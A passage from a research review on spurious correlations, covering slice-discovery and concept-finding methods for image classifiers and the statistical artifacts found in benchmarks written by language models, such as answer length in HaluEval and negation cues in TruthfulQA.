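where i runs over the images and j over the slices. The model assumes that the embeddings in each slice follow a normal distribution, and that each label and prediction has a fixed probability there. The setting γ controls how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance.

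Suppose two slices of equal size contain only waterbirds, and the classifier predicts "landbird" for 80% of the first slice and 20% of the second. It also predicts "landbird" for a waterbird whose embedding is ten times as likely under the second slice as under the first. With γ = 1, the prediction favours the first slice by only 4 to 1, so the image probably belongs to the second. With γ = 2, the prediction favours the first by 16 to 1, which outweighs the embedding. A higher γ therefore gives slices with more uniform errors but less similar images.

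To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's images and subtracts the average embedding of their most common class. It then returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. For a slice of waterbirds on land, subtracting the waterbird average should leave mostly the background.

Spotlight, an earlier method that Eyuboglu and colleagues used for comparison, uses only the embeddings and the loss. It adjusts a round region in the embedding space until the average loss inside is as high as possible. The region must cover at least 2% of the data, since otherwise it could shrink to a single example with high loss. The region can mix false positives with false negatives, whereas Domino's slices tend to contain one kind of error.

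### How many planted slices Domino found

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a trained model and at least one known slice on which the model did poorly. Most settings used photos, 221 used chest X-rays, and 30 used recordings of brain activity. The slices were rare subclasses, groups with many wrong labels, or examples that went against a planted correlation. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photos, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

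The 36% may slightly understate Domino's success, because a trained model can also do poorly on slices that nobody planted, and finding those didn't count. But Domino's clustering was least useful for the planted correlations, which made up more than half of the settings and are the closest to artifacts. A baseline that grouped images by label and prediction did better on these, probably because a strong correlation already determines most of the errors. If a classifier relies on sky to detect birds, its false positives will mostly be pictures of sky without birds, and clustering them adds little.

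Later results also depend heavily on the dataset. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by the share of the ten top-ranked images that belong to the known slice. Domino scores 100% on Waterbirds and 90% on CelebA, but only 24% to 27% on NICO++, which has more varied objects and contexts. The best scores on NICO++ range from 64% to 69%. Waterbirds is evidently too easy to be useful for comparing good methods.

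### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is only useful if someone can draw a correct conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience could do this. The students saw slices produced by Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, as well as random sets of errors as a baseline. The slices came from the results of a model that detected everyday objects in photos, on images of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

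For each slice, a student saw 20 images and wrote a hypothesis describing a group on which the model seemed to do poorly. The researchers then collected other images that matched the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for that object. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching images to test.

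| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images out of 20 that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's slices looked as coherent as Domino's but led to far fewer correct hypotheses. Across both methods, when at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the overall rate of 61%.

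Johnson and colleagues suggest that slices mislead people because the methods select for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of stop signs in snow and 30% of all other stop signs. It would make about 60 errors on 200 snowy photos, and a slice could consist of 20 of those errors. Every image in the slice would show a missed sign in snow, even though snow doesn't affect the error rate. Checking a hypothesis therefore requires images from the whole group, including those the model gets right.

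The students also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For example, they agreed that one slice showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed.

### Mining captions for keywords

Domino chooses its descriptions from a list of phrases prepared in advance. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, avoid such a list by generating captions. Their method, Bias-to-Text, works on one class at a time:

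1. Collect the images of the class that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Write a caption for each with a captioning model.
3. Extract common keywords from the captions.
4. Use CLIP to score how much better each keyword fits the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones.

The score of a keyword a is

s(a) = sim(a, wrong images) − sim(a, correct images)

where sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword's embedding and those of the images. Subtracting the similarity to correct images removes words that fit the whole class. "Bird" is common in captions of misclassified waterbirds, but it describes the correctly classified ones just as well, so its score is close to zero. These are some of the results for Waterbirds and for the "blond" class in CelebA:

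| Class | Keywords and scores |
|---|---|
| Waterbird | bamboo forest 3.61, forest 2.27, woods 2.24, bird −0.09, pond −0.27 |
| Landbird | seagull 3.10, beach 2.45, water 1.51, lake 1.25 |
| Blond | man 1.06, player 0.35, face −0.28, actress −1.63 |

The scores must have been scaled up, because two cosine similarities cannot differ by more than 2. A high-scoring keyword usually names the attribute that conflicts with the spurious one. For example, "man" scores highly for blond people because the classifier associates blond hair with women. For the waterbird class, keyword scores had a correlation of −0.95 with the classifier's performance on images that fit the keyword.

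"Seagull" is a strange keyword for landbirds, because gulls are waterbirds. The captioning model may have misidentified landbirds on beaches as gulls because of the background, which also causes the classifier's errors. The keyword still points to the artifact, but someone who took it literally might conclude that some images were mislabeled.

Sometimes the dataset's labels are wrong. In ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes, the keyword "bee" revealed images of bees labelled "fly". The keyword "flower" revealed ants on flowers that CLIP, used as a classifier, had misclassified as bees. Both keywords come from errors, and only looking at the photos shows whether the label or the classifier was wrong.

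Kim and colleagues also used the keywords to group the training images, then trained a classifier to do well on every group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.7%, compared with 89.9% when they used the true group labels. On CelebA it rose from 47.7% to 90.4%, compared with 90.0% with the true labels. The keywords evidently describe these two artifacts well, though both were already known.

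### Attributes that captions leave out

Bias-to-Text cannot find an attribute that the captions don't mention. Five captioning models all produced "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one produced "lake" or "rainforest". Kim and colleagues expect worse results for medical and satellite images, since captioning models learn mostly from pictures on the web. Even a good caption is unlikely to mention the subtle traces that reveal which hospital an X-ray came from.

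Other records may describe attributes that captions leave out. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) combines medical images with written reports or metadata, such as the patient's age or the angle of the X-ray. It compares images with the same label and looks for attributes whose presence is associated with a much higher error rate. Comparing within a label is sensible because an attribute could otherwise look harmful just because it is common in a difficult class. The method can only find attributes that appear in the reports or metadata.

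### Correlations that cause no test errors

Domino and Bias-to-Text both start from a model's errors, so they need data in which the artifact sometimes misleads the model. The official Waterbirds validation set provides such data because the background does not predict the bird in it. An ordinary held-out sample of 1,000 images would include only about 12 waterbirds on land. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which describes slices by human-readable concepts, draws a new validation set from the training images so that model selection does not reveal the artifact.

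Sometimes the test set contains no images in which a spurious feature would mislead the classifier. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that ImageNet classifiers label pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird" even when there is no bird. In the training set, hummingbird feeders appear only in images from the hummingbird class. If the same is true of the test set, relying on feeders causes no errors there and may improve accuracy. The errors appear only when someone gives the classifier a picture of a feeder without a bird.

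Neuhaus and colleagues looked for spurious features inside a classifier. As they describe it, the earlier Salient ImageNet project had looked for them in individual neurons. For each class, it took the five neurons in the network's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class on average. Five people then judged whether each neuron responded mainly to the object or to something else. The project found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but the top neurons for a class often responded to similar images. It also missed some spurious features, such as the feeder in hummingbird images.

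Neuhaus and colleagues used combinations of neurons instead. If φ(x) is the list of activations for an image x, and w_k is the list of weights that connect those neurons to class k, then multiplying the two lists item by item gives each neuron's contribution to the class's logit. The researchers applied principal component analysis to these contributions across the training images of the class. This finds the independent directions in which the images vary most. The logit can then be written as

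f_k(x) = Σ α_l(x) + constant

where α_l(x) is the contribution of component l. If a feeder component contributes 3 to the logit for "hummingbird", it makes that class about 20 times more probable relative to any other class whose logit stays the same.

To find out what a component responds to, the researchers altered a plain grey image to make α_l as large as possible. They used a classifier trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because with an ordinary classifier the result would look like noise. For each class, they kept the ten components whose generated images the classifier assigned to the class most confidently. A person then looked at each generated image and the five training images with the highest α_l, and marked the component as spurious if these images consistently showed a feature other than the object and the network was responding mainly to that feature.

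Checking all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes, including graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. This is fewer than in Salient ImageNet, but the standard was stricter, since the feature alone had to be enough to make the classifier predict the class.

### Pictures of the feature without the object

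The researchers then tested other classifiers with real photos. They chose 100 of the features and collected 75 images for each from a set of nine million. Two people confirmed that each image showed the feature but not the object. The researchers called the resulting dataset Spurious ImageNet.

Reliance on the spurious feature was measured by AUC, which here is the probability that a classifier gives a higher class score to a real image of the class than to an image with only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignored the feature should have an AUC close to 1.

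| Classifier | Training data | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 used to find the features | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

The larger ImageNet has about 21,000 classes, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. A model trained on it has to learn to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds, which probably explains much of the improvement. Some classes, such as flagpoles and bookshops, remained difficult.

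The researchers kept only images that at least two of four chosen classifiers had misclassified, so the scores don't estimate how often classifiers make such mistakes in ordinary use. One of the four was the ResNet50 in the first row, and its score is low partly because of this selection. The dataset is better for comparing classifiers that were not used in the selection.

### Asking a language model for candidates

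Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have no fixed list of classes, and researchers rarely have access to their training data. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses GPT-4 to guess 32 things that often appear near an object, such as a fire hydrant, and uses further questions to remove unsuitable ones. An object detector then ranks a large set of images by how clearly each shows one of these things, such as a road. The researchers take the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking and ask the vision-language model whether it sees a hydrant.

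They do this separately for images with and without the object. For images that contain it, the gap is

gap = share recognised when the cue is present − share recognised when it is absent

They compute the same gap in false reports for images without the object. Llama 3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants on streets but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Among images with no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

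These are the average results, in per cent, for COCO, a set of everyday photos with 80 kinds of labelled object:

| Model | Recognised, cue present | Recognised, cue absent | Falsely reported, cue present | Falsely reported, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
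| GPT-4o mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

The figures probably overstate the typical effect, because the researchers report only the cue with the largest gap for each object. With 100 images in each group and accuracy near 90%, the gap would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If 15 unrelated cues had no effect, the largest gap would still average about 7 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that they were statistically significant, but this comparison does not correct the size of the gaps. Images without the usual cue may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as an unusual camera angle.

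Another experiment better isolates the effect of the cue. The researchers took COCO photos that contained an object and deleted the parts of the input that showed it. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of cases when the strongest cue was present, compared with 15.1% when it was absent and 5.5% for completely black images. The outline of the deleted area may have revealed the object in some photos, but this should happen about equally often with and without the cue.

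Telling Qwen2-VL which cue misled it most reduced its rate of false reports from 9.5% to 4.8% when the cue was present. But it also reduced the share of real objects the model recognised when the cue was absent, from 91.9% to 88.9%.

SpurLens doesn't need a list of errors, but it can find only cues that GPT-4 suggests and the object detector can recognise. The filter removes candidates such as "sunlight" because they are hard to detect. SpurLens also needs enough images both with and without each cue.

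### From errors to 124 patterns

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test for vision-language models from real mistakes. They began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and narrowed them down in stages:

1. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of the questions incorrectly.
2. GPT-4o judged that a spurious correlation could explain 1,717 of the errors, and people agreed in 194 cases.
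3. An image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it for each case, all with the same correct answer.
4. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 points more accurate without the cue. This left 124.

In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it's raining. Generating pictures of sunny scenes with and without umbrellas tests whether the umbrella is responsible, which can't be determined from the original error. The new pictures may also differ in other ways, but comparing the model's answers on them still gives much stronger evidence than a cluster of errors.

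Only about 1% of the original errors passed every stage. The filtering may have missed other errors caused by artifacts, since GPT-4o made the first selection and the final threshold was high. Still, the small share suggests that errors in general are not good evidence of spurious correlations.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. On the 124 original images, the best score was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. Scores were low partly because the test included only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on a repeat of the test. On the generated pictures with the cue, GPT-4o scored 47.0% and the best score was 51.5%. On random questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

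Fine-tuning on the generated pictures raised Llama 3.2's score from 41.6% to 80.0% on original images with cues it had not trained on. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to attend to the whole scene. However, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. The model may instead have learned that the most obvious answer is usually wrong, an artifact of SpuriVerse that does not hold elsewhere.

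### Slices that are merely hard

Most of these methods treat an image as a single example, which suits classification better than object detection. A detector may find one bicycle in a photo and miss another, so Zhang and colleagues search for slices of individual objects or regions. In their method, GH-ESD, a language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". It bases some of these on the task and others on captions of image regions. A vision-language model then judges how well each region fits each condition. If z_yes and z_no are its logits for answering yes and no, the score is

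c = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

The researchers keep a condition if errors become more common as c increases. To test this, they sort the regions by score, fit lines to small groups of neighbouring regions and take the steepest slope. Taking the steepest of many slopes makes false positives more likely, since a group may contain as few as five regions. But a version based on rank correlation gave nearly the same results, even after correcting for multiple tests.

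To evaluate GH-ESD, three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection error, or slices, in about 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On average, 73% of GH-ESD's ten top-ranked regions belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. This test is easier than a real search because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, while real models also make errors that fit no pattern.

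Many of the slices, such as bicycles partly hidden by people and dumpsters that look like trucks, have little to do with artifacts. A partly hidden bicycle is hard to detect because less of it is visible, and it would still be hard to detect if hidden and fully visible bicycles were equally common in the training data. Finding these slices is still useful. Giving images with partly hidden bicycles more weight in training raised the detector's average precision for bicycles to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

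Error rates alone don't show whether a model fails on a slice of the data because the images are hard or because of an artifact. Once the attribute has been named, one check is to test whether it predicts a label in the training data. Another is to change the attribute while keeping the object equally visible, as the paired images in SpuriVerse are meant to do.

### Searching without any images

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an auditor has no images and can see only a classifier's output probabilities. An image generator turns a text prompt into a picture, and the classifier gives the probability of the target class. One language model then suggests how to improve the prompt, another rewrites it, and the cycle repeats up to 1,000 times. The method also tests individual words from the most successful prompts. Each cycle takes about 15 seconds on two high-end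 processors, so a single class can take four hours.

For Waterbirds, the search started from the phrase "a picture of a bird". A vision-language model described the pictures that the classifier labelled most confidently, and the common descriptions included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Retraining the classifier with the training images grouped by such descriptions gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. The search needed no training images, but the retraining did, so an outside auditor could not have done the retraining.

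In principle, UNBOX can reveal correlations that cause no errors on any available test set, because it generates its own pictures. However, it can find only what the image generator can draw, and a successful prompt doesn't separate the object from its surroundings. Carnemolla and colleagues note, for example, that huskies, snow, a sled and people in winter clothing may all raise the probability of the class "dog sled". Someone who knows what a dog sled is has to decide which of these the classifier should use.

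## Artifacts in benchmarks written by language models

Language models now write many of the questions and answers in new benchmarks because they are much cheaper than crowd workers. Like people, they tend to repeat certain phrases and write answers of a typical length. These patterns become artifacts when they differ between correct and incorrect answers.

### How generation leaves clues

HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations, which are statements that conflict with a source or that nobody can verify. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the question-answering part from 10,000 questions with short correct answers in an older dataset. They had ChatGPT write two wrong answers to each question and then pick the more plausible one. The prompt allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the correct one, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026)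 found in *Judging by the Cover* that the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The selection step could not fix this, because both wrong answers might be too long.

A benchmark can also contain clues to its labels when a model writes every item. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Each model wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for about a third of SNLI's training premises, producing 133,629 training pairs per model.

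The models repeated phrases far more often than the workers had. "Swimming in a pool" occurs over 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set, and "sitting on a bench" occurs over 10,000 times in Mistral's. Swimming and sleeping are both stock activities that contradict most captions, but judging by the word counts, about a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming, while about 3% of SNLI's mention sleeping. The workers' instructions advised them not to reuse a sentence, but each model was given one premise at a time and had no record of what it had written for the others.

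A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses was correct on 86% to 96% of the model-written examples, compared with 72% for SNLI. A much simpler classifier using only ten well-chosen words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data, but on SNLI it did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

Some of the clues probably came from the prompt. "There" is a strong sign of entailment in GPT-4's and Mistral's data, and the example of a true caption in the instructions begins with "There are". Other clues resemble the habits of SNLI's workers. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI's own. GPT-4 seems to follow similar habits more consistently rather than copy SNLI, because its hypotheses share few words with the human ones for the same premises.

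Checking the labels would not have revealed these artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. They used one prompt and models from 2023, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models.

In multiple-choice tests, the options alone can also help identify the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge drawn largely from human exams, where guessing would give 25%. MMLU-Pro extends that test from four options to ten, with extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model scored 41% there, where guessing would give 10%. It scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in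 which a language model had written all the questions and options.

### An audit with six features

A trained language model can show that a benchmark contains clues without showing what they are. Namjoo and colleagues instead used six features that a short program can compute from an answer:

- whether it begins with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no";
- how many negation words it contains;
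- the share of its words that are hedges, such as "probably";
- its length in words;
- the average length of its words;
- the number of different words divided by the total number.

They put the features on a common scale and trained a logistic regression to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, keeping both answers to each question in the same fold so that the classifier never trained on one and predicted the other. Their main measure was AUC, with correct answers as the positive class.

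| Dataset | Who wrote the text | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (question answering) | correct answers by people, incorrect by ChatGPT | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | correct answers by people, incorrect by a language model | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | mostly people | 0.715 |
| MNLI | people | 0.641 |
| SNLI | people | 0.591 |
| FEVER | people | 0.578 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | people | 0.509 |

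HaluEval's artifact is almost entirely a difference in length. Without the features for length and word variety, AUC falls to 0.544. The artifact also appears in HaluBench, which took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval. MedHallu's artifact is less simple, since word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710.

In both of these benchmarks, people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the incorrect ones, so the classifier may be detecting who wrote each answer rather than whether it is true. Having one model write both answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Namjoo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write a true and a false answer to each of 131 ordinary factual questions and told it to ignore length, negation and hedging. A six-feature classifier trained on part of TruthfulQA still picked the true answer in 68% of the pairs.

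TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The audit used the 2025 version, which has 790 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer each. Negation is the main clue to which answer is correct. "No" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, while "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Without the two negation features, AUC drops to 0.592.

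Negation is often part of the right answer to such questions, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. If a superstition is false, "nothing happens" is true. The correlation comes from the choice of questions, like the one between "favorite" and the neutral label in SNLI. It's still a problem for a test of truthfulness, because a model that always chose the negative answer would score well even if it had learned none of the facts.

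A low AUC doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts. SNLI scores only 0.591, even though a model can predict the label from the hypothesis alone about 70% of the time, because none of the six features detects words like "sleeping" or "outdoors". The audit also scores each answer separately, while a model taking a two-choice test can compare them. In Chandak and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B reached 83% on the two-choice TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. Some of that accuracy could come from knowledge, since a model can often recognise a true statement without the question.

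### Pruning TruthfulQA

Namjoo and colleagues' remedy, Audit-Prune, deletes the pairs that contribute most to the pattern:

1. For each pair, compute how far the correct answer exceeds the incorrect one on each feature, in standard deviations.
2. Average these gaps over the whole dataset to find the usual direction of each feature.
3. Give each pair a score for how strongly it follows the usual pattern.
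4. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier, and repeat until AUC is at or below a chosen limit.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that keep AUC within the limit.

If β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f, and Δ_i,f is the gap in pair i, the score is

b_i = Σ |β_f| × |Δ_i,f|

where the sum includes only features whose gap has the same sign as the average gap. Suppose that correct answers usually have more negation and more words, with weights of 0.7 and 0.2. A pair whose correct answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negation and 0.5 higher on length scores 1.15. If the correct answer instead has less negation by the same amount, the pair scores only 0.10. The algorithm therefore removes the first pair and keeps the second, which helps to offset the pattern. Negation remains in the cleaned data but no longer favours the correct answer as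 much.

With a limit of 0.53, the algorithm kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 it had removed and then restored. The kept pairs had an AUC of 0.528, with a 95% interval of 0.503 to 0.557. This is probably slightly optimistic, because the algorithm used the same measure to choose the pairs. The algorithm had to recompute the scores after each removal to reach the limit. When the researchers computed the scores only once and removed pairs in order of score, AUC never fell below 0.583.

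The pruning was uneven across TruthfulQA's 37 categories, although Namjoo and colleagues describe it as broad and every category kept at least one pair. It kept 1 of 10 questions about politics, 6 of 22 about superstitions, and 78 of 100 in the general "misconceptions" category. The cleaned benchmark therefore tests a somewhat different mix of knowledge.

The researchers compared Audit-Prune with an adapted version of AFLite, the embedding-based filter described earlier. They also checked whether each smaller benchmark ranked 14 open models in the same order as the full one:

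| How the 476 pairs were chosen | AUC of the six features | Rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 0.915 |
| AFLite | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| At random | 0.715 | 0.945 |

Audit-Prune was bound to do well on AUC because it minimises AUC. AFLite may have removed other clues that the six features can't detect.

The ranking test is harder to interpret. In a larger comparison with 50 random subsets, the average correlation was 0.961, and 8% of the subsets had lower correlations than Audit-Prune. The cleaned benchmark therefore changed the ranking slightly more than a typical random subset, but not by an unusual amount. If some models had relied on negation much more than others, cleaning should have changed the ranking, so a high correlation may mean only that these models relied on it about equally or not at all. All 14 models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B,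 were small or old by the standards of 2026.

A further experiment tested what classifiers learn from the uncleaned data. The researchers had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the usual cues point the wrong way. In one pair about juice cleanses, the false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", while the true one says plainly that healthy organs eliminate toxins. They then trained logistic regressions on the internal representations of nine models, using either all of TruthfulQA, a random 476 pairs or the cleaned 476. These are the accuracies for four of the nine, where guessing gives 50%:

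| Model | All pairs | Random 476 | Cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

Cleaning significantly improved accuracy for five of the nine and made no significant difference on the 131 ordinary questions. An accuracy of 26.7% is strong evidence that the classifier had learned to prefer negative or hedged answers. A classifier given only the six features got every reversed pair wrong even after training on the cleaned data, so some of the signal evidently survived the cleaning.

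### Valid questions that are easier

Readers of a generated benchmark mostly notice wrong labels and badly written questions. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) examined whether generated questions that pass a check for these problems are as difficult as human-written ones. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation, and DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic over a passage.

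The researchers needed several rounds to get valid questions. The original instructions for crowd workers gave poor results, so they wrote new prompts, generated eight questions per passage and had the model filter them. One of the researchers judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions in the final samples valid. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated and human-written questions without knowing which was which. They judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions and 58% of the originals valid, a difference of only about two questions. They often preferred the generated questions, perhaps because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

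The generated questions were nevertheless easier for all five models tested. The CondaQA figures are accuracies, while the DROP figures measure the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, both in per cent:

| Model | CondaQA: human | Generated | DROP: human | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
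| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo gained no more than the other models, so familiarity with its own writing is not the main explanation for the gains. The models' ranking also changed, with GPT-4o last on the human-written CondaQA and first on the generated version.

Llama 3.3 was an exception on a stricter measure, which counts a CondaQA question only if a model answers it correctly for the original passage and three edited versions. It scored 51.2% on the human-written data and 36.4% on the generated data. The percentages imply only 43 or 44 of these groups of four passages in each dataset, so this reversal could be due to chance.

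These results show that the generated questions are less difficult, but not that artifacts are the cause. Gill and colleagues suggest that the questions may contain systematic patterns, but the questions could also just require less reasoning. Filtering may have contributed too. Gill and colleagues kept only generated questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer, which removes ambiguous questions and probably some hard ones.

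Better generation methods may recover some of the difficulty. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that simply prompting GPT-4o mini for questions gave less varied wording and poor control over difficulty. For questions modelled on MMLU-Pro, the correlation between intended and actual difficulty was only 0.021. The paper's system checks each step, discards near-duplicates and uses the hardest questions so far as examples for the next ones. Across 12 models, accuracy on its questions correlated at 0.967 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that generated benchmarks can rank models sensibly, but it doesn't rule out artifacts, especially since MMLU-Pro contains many model-written options.

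### When no model trains on the benchmark

Researchers usually test large language models on a benchmark without first training them on it. One might therefore object that the models have no chance to learn its artifacts, so a classifier trained on the test answers reveals little about the models' scores.

However, the same patterns can appear in other training data. VSI-Bench uses templated questions about the layout of rooms shown in videos, and the answer to over half of its counting questions is 2. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates but with different scenes. Its score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the videos and from 25.9% to 44.7% without them. Although the model had never seen the test set, much of what it learned was evidently about the questions rather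 than the videos. Training on text from a language model could have a similar effect on benchmarks written by that model. The text and the benchmark need not come from the same model, since Proebsting and Poliak's classifiers also did well on data from language models other than the one they had trained on.

A method can also benefit from a cue without learning it. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found that the length of a response often detects hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods do. A detector that adds up a model's uncertainty over all the words in an answer will tend to give longer answers higher totals, so it will look accurate on HaluEval even if the model's uncertainty about each word is unrelated to whether the answer is true.

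Language models can answer many multiple-choice questions from the options alone, without being trained to do so. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, and all 12 did better than chance. GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning sometimes pointed to a superficial cue. Given the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model chose the bottle. This is direct evidence that the model used a cue, but only for one question.

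More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered incorrectly. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, though these explanations passed several checks. Much of the above-chance performance therefore seems to come from knowledge and inference rather than artifacts.

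Knowledge also seems to explain most of the results on a human-written exam for Ukrainian judges. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that choosing the longest option gave 27.8% accuracy, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% from the options alone. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option, "perform minor everyday transactions", uses the wording of the law, and a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the law can recognize the correct wording without reading the question.

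Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku could usually answer this way. Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Filtering a benchmark with one model may therefore leave artifacts that a stronger model can use. Rewriting the wrong options instead lowered accuracy to 16.8%. Ovcharov considers this result just as exploitable, but guessing among the three options the model didn't choose would succeed only about 28% of the time.

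For other artifacts, the evidence of exploitation comes only from trained models. Brown and colleagues compared Qwen2-7B's score on several visual benchmarks, without the images or videos, before and after training it on the rest of the test set:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
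| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

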